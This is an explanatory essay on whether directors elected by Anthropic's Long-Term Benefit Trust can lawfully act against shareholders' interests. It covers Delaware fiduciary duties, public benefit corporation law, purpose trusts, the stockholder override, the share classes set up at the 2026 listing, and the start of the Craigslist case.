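# Can directors appointed by an independent trust act against shareholders' interests?

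## How company directors are chosen and whom they owe duties to

A corporation's board of directors hires the chief executive and makes or approves the largest decisions. Normally the stockholders elect the board, and the board owes legal duties to the company and to them. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, the power to elect most directors belongs instead to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's job is to keep Anthropic to its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors it elects still owe duties to all the stockholders, including investors who had no say in choosing them.

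Suppose directors appointed by an independent trust withhold a profitable model from sale to protect people outside the company, because they think it is too dangerous. The investors lose money as a result. Can the directors lawfully do that, and if not, who could stop them?

The answers now matter financially, because Anthropic filed confidentially on June 1, 2026 to sell shares to the public. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, discussed the filing alongside a new paper by Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there. Fried and Reiter warn that "mission guardians", people whom a company's governance arrangements empower to override investors to protect its mission, may cost investors a great deal and still bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Their warning is about how guardians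 behave, whereas what guardians are legally allowed to do depends largely on Delaware law, because Anthropic, like most large American companies, is a Delaware corporation.

### Two kinds of accountability

Directors are accountable to the people who can elect and remove them, and to the people who can enforce their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. Where a company has a single class of stock, the same people hold both powers, and there is little reason to distinguish them. In its account of the Trust, Anthropic says that by default only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock, which gives directors another reason to serve stockholders' interests.

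Founders have considerable freedom to decide who elects a company's directors. Under section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business. Stockholders who dislike a decision generally cannot reverse it themselves, and their main remedy is to change the board. But the certificate of incorporation (the charter that a company files with the state) may give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. Only the holders of that class may then vote to remove such a director without cause. Investors also use this arrangement. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it also created a board seat for investors in its Series C and later financing rounds to fill. The Trust fills its own seats through a special class of stock that carries votes for directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who were outside counsel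 to Anthropic and helped design the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this stock has only a very small financial claim. Stockholders therefore still technically elect the whole board, but one of them, the Trust, has almost no financial interest in the share price.

A charter can give directors elected by one class of stock longer terms or more votes than other directors, but they owe the same duties to the corporation and its stockholders as the rest of the board. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, being put on the board by a party with an interest in a deal is not, by itself, evidence that a director has a conflict. A trust-appointed director may therefore lose the seat for disappointing the Trust, but may also face a stockholder lawsuit for serving its purposes too eagerly.

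Directors of a Delaware corporation owe their duties to the corporation and to its stockholders as investors in that one company, according to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, had sued Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors. He argued that sensible investors spread their money over the whole market and so care about how the economy does, and that Meta's directors should therefore stop making profits in ways that damage the economy. Laster, the Delaware judge, dismissed the suit. He thought the rule was so basic that no earlier Delaware decision had needed to state it.

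The ruling closes off an argument that would otherwise suit a safety-minded board rather well. A director might reason that stockholders in an AI company are also human beings, who breathe the same air as everyone else and would suffer in an AI disaster, so that protecting humanity is protecting stockholders. On Laster's reasoning that will not do in an ordinary corporation. The duty runs to people as holders of the stock, and their other interests in life, as employees, customers or citizens, do not come into it. The director would have to show that the disaster threatened the company itself. (For a large enough disaster, that may not be hard.)

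### What the duties require, and how courts enforce them

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of what is material to a decision and to read critically what management gives them. Courts intervene only for gross negligence, which *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide to the state's company law, describes as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary.

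The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the best interests of the corporation. They may not arrange an unfair deal for their own benefit or take unreasonable steps to keep their seats. They also may not have the company break the law, even when that would be profitable. Under the guide's most general formula, directors may not put any "personal motive" ahead of the corporation and its stockholders. That wording seems broad enough to cover personal convictions as well as greed. A trust-appointed director with no shares and no side business does not face the most familiar financial temptations, but could still be disloyal by putting a private cause ahead of the company's interests.

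Courts still give directors wide discretion under the business judgment rule. This presumption means a court leaves a decision alone, even if it turns out badly, as long as the directors who made it informed themselves, had no conflicting interest and acted in good faith. If a majority of the board has a conflicting interest, the presumption may no longer apply. The directors must then generally prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the corporation, a much harder standard to meet.

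The rule creates a gap between what directors ought to do and what a court will check. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is the content of the duties, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies to the facts. In Theodora Holding v. Henderson (1969), the Court of Chancery (the Delaware court that hears most disputes about directors' duties) let a company's charitable donation stand because the directors rationally believed that it would promote the value of the firm. If a board made the same gift purely for the recipients' sake, it would depart from the standard of conduct. But if it kept quiet about its reasons, a judge who saw an informed decision, no conflict of interest and a plausible business reason would probably never find out. Much of an ordinary board's freedom to benefit people other than shareholders comes from this gap.

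Directors who lose in court often pay nothing. Under section 102(b)(7), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, a charter may include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or a transaction that brought the director an improper personal benefit. It also covers only damages, so a judge may still block a decision before it takes effect. Officers such as the chief executive get less protection, since a charter cannot free them from damages in claims brought by the corporation or on its behalf.

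Claims of that last sort matter a great deal because most bad board decisions harm the corporation directly and stockholders only through the fall in the value of their shares. The claim therefore belongs to the corporation, but the board decides whether the corporation sues, and few boards will sue themselves. Courts created the derivative suit to solve this problem. A stockholder sues on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company. Under section 327, in the Delaware Code's *Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders* subchapter, the plaintiff must have held stock at the time of the wrong or have received it afterwards by operation of law, as an heir does. This prevents people from buying a share just to sue over a past wrong. In an ordinary corporation, the plaintiff can hold any number of shares, as H2O's *DGCL § 327*, a page in an open legal casebook,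 notes.

A director cannot bring such a suit. In Schoon v. Smith, a director of Troy Corporation, a private company in which separate series of shares carry separate rights to elect directors, asked for permission to bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf. The Delaware Supreme Court refused. Judges had let stockholders bring these suits only "to prevent a complete failure of justice", and since stockholders could already sue, the court saw no need to let directors do so too. It added that the legislature could give directors this right by statute and had chosen not to. A trust-appointed director whose colleagues abandon the mission can therefore argue, vote against them and complain to the trust, but cannot, as a director, sue them on the company's behalf.

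### The public benefit corporation

The rules above apply to an ordinary corporation, where only stockholders' interests count as an end in themselves. But Laster pointed out that a company's charter may limit its purposes or reshape its directors' duties. Since 2013 Delaware has also offered a ready-made alternative, the public benefit corporation, or PBC. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a stated public benefit. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs whose shares trade on public markets or soon will. Anthropic is a PBC, and this status is separate from the Trust.

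Section 362, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, contains the definition. The charter of a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit. That can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Section 365(a) then turns the definition into an instruction to the board, which must weigh three things against one another in running the company:

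- the stockholders' financial interests,
- what is best for the people whom the company's conduct materially affects,
- and the public benefit that the charter names.

The second and third items, the people a PBC's conduct affects and its stated benefit, are easy to confuse. If a PBC's stated benefit is cheap medicine for poor countries, its board also has to consider the neighbours of its factory. They have no particular connection with that benefit, but the factory's pollution affects them. For an AI company whose stated benefit is the good of humanity, the two items overlap almost entirely.

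This balancing duty sets no weights or order of priority. Directors may not let the mission automatically override other interests, nor may they treat it as a formality. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) says PBC directors "can and must" balance these interests. The Court of Chancery took the same view in July 2026, in its first ruling on the duties of PBC directors. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the ruling as holding that directors' duties have a different purpose in a PBC. An ordinary board must justify benefits to outsiders by their value to stockholders. A PBC board does not have to, though it must still count stockholders' losses as a cost.

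Courts review these decisions leniently too. A statutory safe harbor protects balancing decisions that are informed, disinterested and not irrational. Under section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of an exculpation clause, unless the charter provides otherwise. So in a PBC with the usual clause, directors who honestly misjudge the balance will not owe damages.

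The people whom the mission is meant to help cannot enforce it under this statute. Under section 365(b), a director owes no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit or any interest materially affected by the company's conduct. Only stockholders, who may lose money because of the mission, can sue over how directors balance the competing interests, and they need a minimum holding to do so. A PBC must also send its stockholders a progress report at least every two years, but it doesn't have to make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

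The exclusion makes sense because nearly anyone might claim an interest in "the long-term benefit of humanity", and a court that heard all those claims would end up running the company. Laster raised a similar worry about McRitchie's theory, under which judges would have had to decide whether Meta's directors could prove that their choices did no harm to the economy as a whole. But the exclusion leaves the mission in a weak position. Directors may pursue it and are even told to weigh it, while stockholders keep the right to vote and sue. Anthropic says it went further than the PBC form because that form allows directors to balance other interests but doesn't make them accountable to anyone except stockholders. Since the law offered no way to give the public a right to sue, Anthropic changed who elects directors.

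### Purpose trusts

The body that elects the directors needs its own legal form, which should not have owners, since owners would want dividends. Anthropic chose a purpose trust. In a typical private trust, one person hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for the benefit of named people, such as the giver's children. These beneficiaries can hold the trustee to account by going to court if the trustee steals or neglects the property. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. For example, the trustee might have to care for a collection of paintings, or hold a company's shares so that the company stays independent.

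Courts in common-law countries long distrusted purpose trusts. As Appleby's *Purpose trusts* (2026) explains, these trusts had no beneficiary who could enforce them, and a trustee whom nobody can sue is in practice free to do anything. Charitable trusts were an exception because a public official, usually the attorney general, can enforce them. Trusts for other purposes needed legislation. Delaware's statute makes a trust valid for any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain, and lets the trust's founding document appoint someone to enforce it. If nobody holds that role, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

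Delaware's *House Bill No. 103* revised these rules in August 2025 for both existing and new trusts. The person who enforces the trust is now called the "enforcer" and owes fiduciary duties in that role unless the trust document provides otherwise. The document may also give the enforcer, or someone else, the exclusive right to bring a case. Outsiders can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if they have an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest". If the purpose is to benefit humanity at large, most people presumably have only a general public interest and so cannot ask. The gap in the PBC statute therefore recurs at the level of the trust, which makes it very important who the enforcer is. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's Trust may be enforced by the company and by sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders.

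Before Anthropic set up its trust, some owners had already used purpose trusts to pass on a company without selling it, an arrangement known as steward-ownership. Oregon created a "stewardship trust" for this in 2019 because the model statute that many states had copied carried restrictions that got in the way of running a business (Oregon State Bar, 2025). Facebook used Delaware's statute to set up a trust to provide independent oversight, a choice that Business Law Today (2019) attributed partly to the freedom Delaware gives people to write their own terms. Anthropic added something new by having its trustees elect most of the board of a company with outside investors.

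### Three senses of "against shareholders' interests"

Acting against shareholders' interests can mean very different things, and the law treats them differently. The board's reason for a decision matters more than its cost to shareholders. The earlier example of a board that keeps a profitable AI model off the market illustrates this.

**(a) Giving up profit now for the company's later benefit.** The directors fear that a serious accident would drive away customers and bring in regulators, so they wait, which reduces this year's revenue. In an ordinary corporation this is lawful, and the business judgment rule protects it. A PBC board may do the same, since it is protecting the stockholders' financial interests along with any others it is considering. The directors' duty does not require them to satisfy stockholders who want a quick return. Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle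 of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), written by the firm that defended Meta's board against McRitchie, describes the directors' task as maximizing the corporation's long-term value. Pursuing that value can also benefit outsiders. In Unocal, a takeover case of the 1980s, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that directors facing a hostile bid may consider its effect on employees, customers and creditors. Laster reads this as recognizing that harm to such groups can harm the company and, in the end, its stockholders.

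**(b) Lowering stockholder value for the sake of others.** Here the directors believe that releasing the model would be profitable in both the short and long term, with no later harm to the company, but they withhold it because it would endanger people outside the company. Directors of an ordinary corporation breach their duty if that is their real purpose, though the business judgment rule may keep a court from discovering it. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may do it if they honestly balance the interests involved and give due weight to the stockholders' financial interests. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the ordinary rule in the 1986 Revlon case. Revlon's directors were selling the company, and they favoured one bidder partly because he promised to support the price of notes that the company had issued earlier. The court held that they had breached their duty of loyalty,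 because helping the noteholders at that stage could not benefit the stockholders.

The law professors Lyman Johnson and David Millon take a less strict view of the ordinary corporation, arguing that corporate law gives companies broad discretion to "temper the pursuit of profit by regard for other values". *Corporate Power Is Corporate Purpose II* quotes them and disagrees, arguing that they have mistaken what the law ought to be for what it is. Johnson and Millon have a point about what boards get away with, but their account of directors' duty is hard to reconcile with McRitchie and Revlon. The PBC form removes most of the practical need to settle the argument, which is a good reason for a company with a mission to adopt it.

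**(c) The directors harm stockholders for no reason the law recognizes.** For example, they might act because a rival has promised them jobs if the model is never released, act to spite a founder, or throw away the company's property for nothing. Directors of an ordinary corporation breach their duties by such conduct, and the business judgment rule does not protect them. PBC directors are not protected either, because the safe harbor excludes decisions made for private gain and decisions that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", whatever mission the directors invoke.

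## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: what it controls and who can overrule it

A PBC board can give up profit to benefit outsiders, but whether it does depends a good deal on who can replace its directors. At Anthropic, who holds that power has changed several times since 2021, most recently when the company listed its shares on November 19, 2026.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for trustees and had outside lawyers and scholars check the legal structure for weaknesses. When its Series C financing round closed, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds.

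Anthropic reasoned that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that account for how a company's dealings with them affect them. The general public cannot, so a company can harm it without compensating it. Economists call these harms externalities. Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large ones, including national security risks and economic disruption, before laws addressed them. PBC status already let its directors weigh those harms, but only stockholders could hold the directors accountable. The trust's designers therefore created what Anthropic called "a different kind of stockholder", one that could replace a director for neglecting the public.

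The Trust was to gain power over Anthropic's board in stages. Morley and colleagues describe a board of five, of whom the Trust would elect one at first, then two, and finally three. Each step would depend on time or a fundraising milestone, but Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. The company wanted to be able to fix problems with an untried arrangement. It also thought that a company works best with few people to consult while it is young, and needs more checks as it matures and its effects on society grow.

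Five trustees cast the Trust's votes, and its terms are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in Anthropic. (A sixth, administrative trustee is a Delaware trust institution with narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law.) Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation
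- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US

Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors. They serve one-year terms so that their peers regularly reconsider whether they should stay. Before appointing a new trustee, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the company cannot veto the appointment.

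The Trust's purpose matches the company's, so the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trustee who considered only safety and gave stockholders' financial interests no weight would depart from the Trust's own terms, regardless of what company law may require of the Trust as a stockholder.

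Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could change the company or its business. Under the charter in force in early October 2026, these included transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources they reasonably need. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far larger than the benefit.

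The right to notice does not let the trustees forbid anything. If they dislike a planned transfer, they have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them before it happens. Anthropic did not expect this to happen often. It said in 2023 that the Trust would stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, in the prospectus for its share sale, the company denies that the Trust has any authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. Trustees who want to keep a dangerous model off the market therefore have to rely on the board, most of whose members they can choose, to order it.

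### The board and the trustees in 2026

By spring 2026 the board had grown from five seats to seven, and the number of seats the Trust would eventually fill had grown from three to four. On April 14 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined three other directors appointed by the Trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software executive. His appointment gave the Trust's appointees a majority of the board within the promised four years.

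The majority lasted only until May, when Kreps stepped down after two years on the board. Loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. By October 7 the Trust had not replaced him, so the board had three directors appointed by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Holders of ordinary common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Yasmin Razavi held the outside investors' seat.

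The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for several months, if the board had split evenly between the Trust's appointees and the others, Dario Amodei could have decided the question, even though the Trust controlled a majority of the seats throughout. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", which includes vacant seats. This wording protects the Trust against a board that adds seats to dilute its vote, but not against vacancies in the Trust's own seats, which only the trustees can fill.

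Even on a full board, trust-appointed directors outnumber the others by only four to three. If one of them sides with the three directors the Trust did not appoint, those four win the vote, and the trustees can respond only afterwards, by removing that director or choosing someone else. Trustees who want a reliable majority in a crisis therefore have to pick people who will stick to their views when the chief executive, the president and perhaps most of the staff disagree with them.

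An earlier version of the charter further limited what the Trust's appointees could do on their own. Certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the investors' own director. On a board of seven, 61 percent means five votes, one more than the Trust's appointees could supply. Loops found that this rule had been removed by October 2026, though a separate investors' agreement, also unpublished, may still have given the investors' director some special powers.

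The trustees have changed more than the directors. Of the original five, only Shah remained in October 2026. Christiano has since joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose experience in law and international affairs Shah had praised when Anthropic announced his appointment, was also no longer a trustee. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names three trustees besides Shah. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October, when the fifth seat was empty.

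The trustees are people of standing who do not need Anthropic's approval, but fewer of them have first-hand knowledge of AI safety. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' published careers lend his view some support. Christiano made his name in research on controlling AI systems, and none of the four current trustees did. A trustee who has to decide whether a director was right to call a model too dangerous will depend heavily on what experts report, and many of the best-informed experts work for Anthropic.

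The trustees' independence also depends partly on who chose the first of them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that the whole arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped select the initial trustees. That could protect the mission, since founders who care about it would pick people who do too, or it could produce trustees who hesitate to oppose the founders. Almost all the original trustees have left, which has weakened the direct link, but each new trustee was chosen by people whose own selection traces back to that first choice.

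### The stockholder override

The original documents contained several ways of changing the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree to a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with Anthropic's directors. After that, the trustees would in effect have been making a deal with their own appointees. Under the stockholder override, a large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change alone, without the trustees' consent.

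The investor majority needed to overrule the Trust rises as the Trust's power grows. Reports have put it at 75 percent, later increasing to 85 percent, but the 2023 accounts by Anthropic and its lawyers give no figure. An investor supermajority may also be able to terminate the Trust. Jesse Fried, a Harvard professor who has criticized mission guardians, drew attention to this power in Fortune (2026).

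Loops searched the charter for a power to overrule the Trust and did not find one. Under the charter, Class T stock could convert into ordinary common stock only with the Trust's consent and the support of supermajorities in several classes. Loops concluded that any power to dismantle the Trust without its consent must come from the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026. A voting agreement to which the Trust is apparently a party was not public either. The charter provided that signing it would not count as a transfer of the Class T stock. Loops raised the possibility that the voting agreement binds the Trust to choose directors in certain ways, but it may equally well contain nothing of interest.

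Because of this secrecy, some people who follow AI safety have complained that the Trust may be powerless. If others can cancel the Trust's power, its strength depends on how hard that is to do. Outsiders cannot estimate the difficulty without knowing which shares count, how large a majority is needed and how quickly the stockholders can act. If a few large investors could assemble the votes in a week, the trustees would know it and would probably avoid any dispute serious enough to provoke an override. The investors would then never need to use the override, and the Trust would appear to outsiders to be working well.

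The designers defended the override as a precaution for an experiment. Anthropic wrote that people rarely get such a structure right on the first try, and that it was not ready to recommend the Trust as an example to others. Trustees who elect their own successors might prove foolish or lose interest in the company's survival, and without an override the stockholders could do very little about it. Morley and colleagues call the provision a kind of failsafe that protects stockholders' interests. They argue that the threshold should rise because the company will have gained experience and because commitment will be needed more as its technology becomes more powerful.

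The voting threshold supports the designers' case more than the critics acknowledged. If a change needs 85 percent of the votes, slightly more than 15 percent can block it. Outside investors would have struggled to reach 85 percent if the founders and employees held stock that counted toward the vote and opposed the change together.

But the investors might not have to act alone. If the trust-appointed directors dismissed the chief executive or shelved the company's best model for a year, the founders might feel betrayed, employees might see their shares lose value, and investors might worry about their returns. All of them would then have a reason to vote the same way, making 85 percent quite attainable in the circumstances for which Anthropic created the Trust. The critics' case is therefore stronger if the company's own leaders join the revolt than if investors act alone.

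The designers have explained why an override should exist, but that does not justify keeping its terms secret from the people whose interests the Trust is supposed to protect. A failsafe works just as well when its terms are public, so loops was right to ask Anthropic to publish both agreements.

### The structure at the listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of stock that would give its seven co-founders collective control over most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company filed its prospectus publicly on October 26 and went public on November 19. The prospectus divides Anthropic's common stock into five classes.

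| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
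| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

In the general vote, stockholders vote as a body on matters that include electing the directors the Trust does not choose. The Class F share carries just over half of that vote. The Trust's share has no part in it but has power over the Class T seats, on which the Class F share has no say. Together, the Trust and the founders can elect the entire board.

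On September 17, Anthropic merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. The very small financial claim they carried no longer exists.

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it. If no majority agrees, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes, which gives public holders real influence on that question. Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share. Each founder can give away 98 percent of his or her shares and still take part in directing it, and all seven have pledged to give 80 percent to charitable causes. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares represents about 5 percent of the company. On those figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic and control more than half of the general vote.

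The listing also changed who chooses the three directors outside the Trust's control. Later investors had their own seat, which Anthropic had meant to give them a direct voice on the board "into the future". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, says that a joint vote of Class F and Class A will fill all three seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of them, and the draft had not yet named the third director. Since the founders hold 50.1 percent of that vote, outside investors can no longer fill any of these seats against the founders' wishes, and they have lost more power over the board in this change than the Trust has.

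Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is exempt from some of the usual requirements, including having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, traces this status to the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on its nominating committee. An arrangement designed to make the board independent of the company's commercial interests has therefore allowed the nominating committee to be less independent than Nasdaq usually requires. The practical harm may be small, because the committee cannot take the Class T seats away from the Trust. Narasimhan and Liddell, both trust-appointed directors, sit on the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director.

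Founders leave Founder LLC if they quit Anthropic, die or sell too many shares, and the other members can remove a member for cause. The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. According to the Reuters report on the draft, the founders' successors count as well as the founders, so the share could outlast several of the people who now control it. Once the share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, with one group up for election each year. Companies once commonly adopted staggered terms to slow down hostile takeovers, because a buyer who acquires most of the stock still has to wait for several elections. Most large American companies have since returned to electing every director annually. Anthropic has long worried about its technology falling into the wrong hands, which may explain why it chose staggered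 terms.

Anthropic warned prospective investors in its draft prospectus that the structure might lead to decisions that conflict with financial interests in the short, medium or long term, Reuters reported. The reference to the long term is unusual, since it meant warning buyers of Class A stock that some costly decisions might never pay off.

### Who can remove the directors or end the Trust now

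Suppose again that the directors hold back a profitable model because they think it's too dangerous. This time the four trust-appointed directors outvote the other three, and the founders are convinced the decision is a mistake.

Public stockholders have almost no power to overrule the Trust by voting. They have no vote on the four Class T seats, and on most other questions the founders have more votes than they do. Anthropic's prospectus states that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of stockholder votes, "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares on ordinary matters. If they sell those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes, but those votes still fall within the 49.9 percent that Class A holders share.

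The founders have more power, though less over these four directors than one might expect from 50.1 percent. Only the Trust can remove its own appointees without cause. Stockholders may be able to remove a director for cause, but that requires serious misconduct, and a good-faith decision about a model would hardly qualify. Adding board seats would not help the founders either, because Class T directors must hold a majority of the authorized seats. Changing the charter would ordinarily require a resolution of the board, where the trust-appointed directors have the majority. It would also require a separate vote of any class whose special rights the change would damage.

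The founders can still try to persuade one of the four directors. They can also appeal to the trustees, who must hear the chief executive's views on new trustees and who rely on the company for much of their information. If one of the Class T seats is vacant, the founders may not need to persuade anyone, provided the chief executive kept the tie-breaking vote after the changes that accompanied the listing.

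After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. The second claim cannot be true of ordinary votes, because the Class F share carries no vote on the Class T directors, employees' Class E stock carries a vote only on limited matters, and stockholders cannot directly reverse a board decision about a model by vote. If the claim is true, it must concern a vote to change or end the Trust's powers.

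That reading is plausible. Anthropic created a class of stock for employees that has no economic rights and no general vote, so it must exist for some special purpose, which Popular AI describes as voting on specified protections. A month before the prospectus appeared, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employees' stock to act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The tie would most likely be between the founders, who dominate one vote, and the Trust, which dominates the other. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure is very difficult and requires substantial agreement from a variety of parties. That fits a rule under which neither the founders nor the employees can act alone. It fits less well with the idea that the two together always suffice, because "a variety of parties" might also include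 the public stockholders or the trustees.

If the old thresholds still applied and counted the general vote, the founders would start with 50.1 percent. To reach 85 percent, they would need another 34.9, or about 70 percent of all Class A votes. To reach 75 percent, they would need about half of the Class A votes. The founders own many Class A shares and employees presumably own some, but they would still need many outside investors to join them. Mowshowitz is therefore right without qualification only if the new structure replaced the old threshold with one that insiders can meet more easily, such as a vote of the founders' and employees' classes. The existence of Class E stock makes that quite likely but does not prove it.

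Outside investors are no longer the main danger to the Trust. They hold less than half of the general vote, so they cannot reach a 75 percent majority of it without the founders. They could end the Trust alone only if the override counted something else, such as the amount of stock each holder owns. The founders may well defend the Trust, since they built it and accepted its majority on their own board. But if they came to see the trustees as the obstacle to their mission, the override would need the support of Anthropic's employees, who work for the founders and whose shares would probably gain value if the profitable model went on sale. Some of those employees joined Anthropic because they feared what careless companies might do with AI, and they might side with the Trust for that reason.

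When the Class F share ends, Class A holders will elect the three remaining directors in stages, while the Trust keeps its majority because Class T stock has no expiration date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company then. But the Trust will also have lost the founders' block of votes, which might have protected it, so a large majority of public stockholders could again become the main threat if the override survives in roughly its original form. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its Class T stock. Even if the stock passed to a holder with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit purpose.

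The trustees answer mostly to one another. Stockholders do not elect them, and a trustee can serve repeated one-year terms as long as the other trustees remain satisfied. The company and the stockholders entitled to enforce the Trust's terms in court could restrain trustees who ignored the Trust's purpose, but they would have no say in how honest trustees pursue it.

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on a question such as whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Delaware law makes the board the final authority in any case, so a trust-appointed majority could insist on deciding. But it would have to learn of the question before management acted, and management controls much of the information that reaches the board.

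Public investors have almost no power to choose Anthropic's directors, so those who think the directors have gone too far can only sell their shares or sue. The listing has made suing possible for many more of them. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders who want to enforce a PBC's balancing duty must together hold at least 2 percent of its shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic, 2 percent would have been worth $30 billion.

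## Craigslist, 2010: an ordinary company may not put its mission above its stockholders

The $2 million minimum applies only to suits over how a PBC's directors balance competing interests. If Anthropic were an ordinary corporation, an investor with a single share could sue over a decision to put the mission first, and the directors could not cite a balancing duty in their defence. Delaware's best-known ruling on directors who openly put something else ahead of profit is about Craigslist, a classified advertising website.

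Craigslist was a for-profit Delaware corporation that its owners ran largely as a community service. Nearly all its advertisements were free. It charged only for job advertisements in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. About 34 people ran it from a Victorian house in San Francisco. Its founder, Craig Newmark, owned 42.6 percent, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned 29 percent. According to Internet News' *Craigslist, eBay at Odds in Court Papers*, Buckmaster bewildered investors at a 2006 conference by telling them that Craigslist had no desire to maximize its sales.

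The auction company eBay owned the other 28.4 percent. It had bought the shares in 2004 from a stockholder who wanted Craigslist to charge for more of its services. Of the $32 million eBay paid, Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each. In June 2007 eBay launched a rival site, Kijiji, in the United States. Its contract with Newmark and Buckmaster allowed it to compete, but by doing so eBay lost its veto over new shares and changes to the charter, and became free to sell its stake to anyone. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell. It refused, and in January 2008 they used their two seats on the three-member board to take three measures against it.

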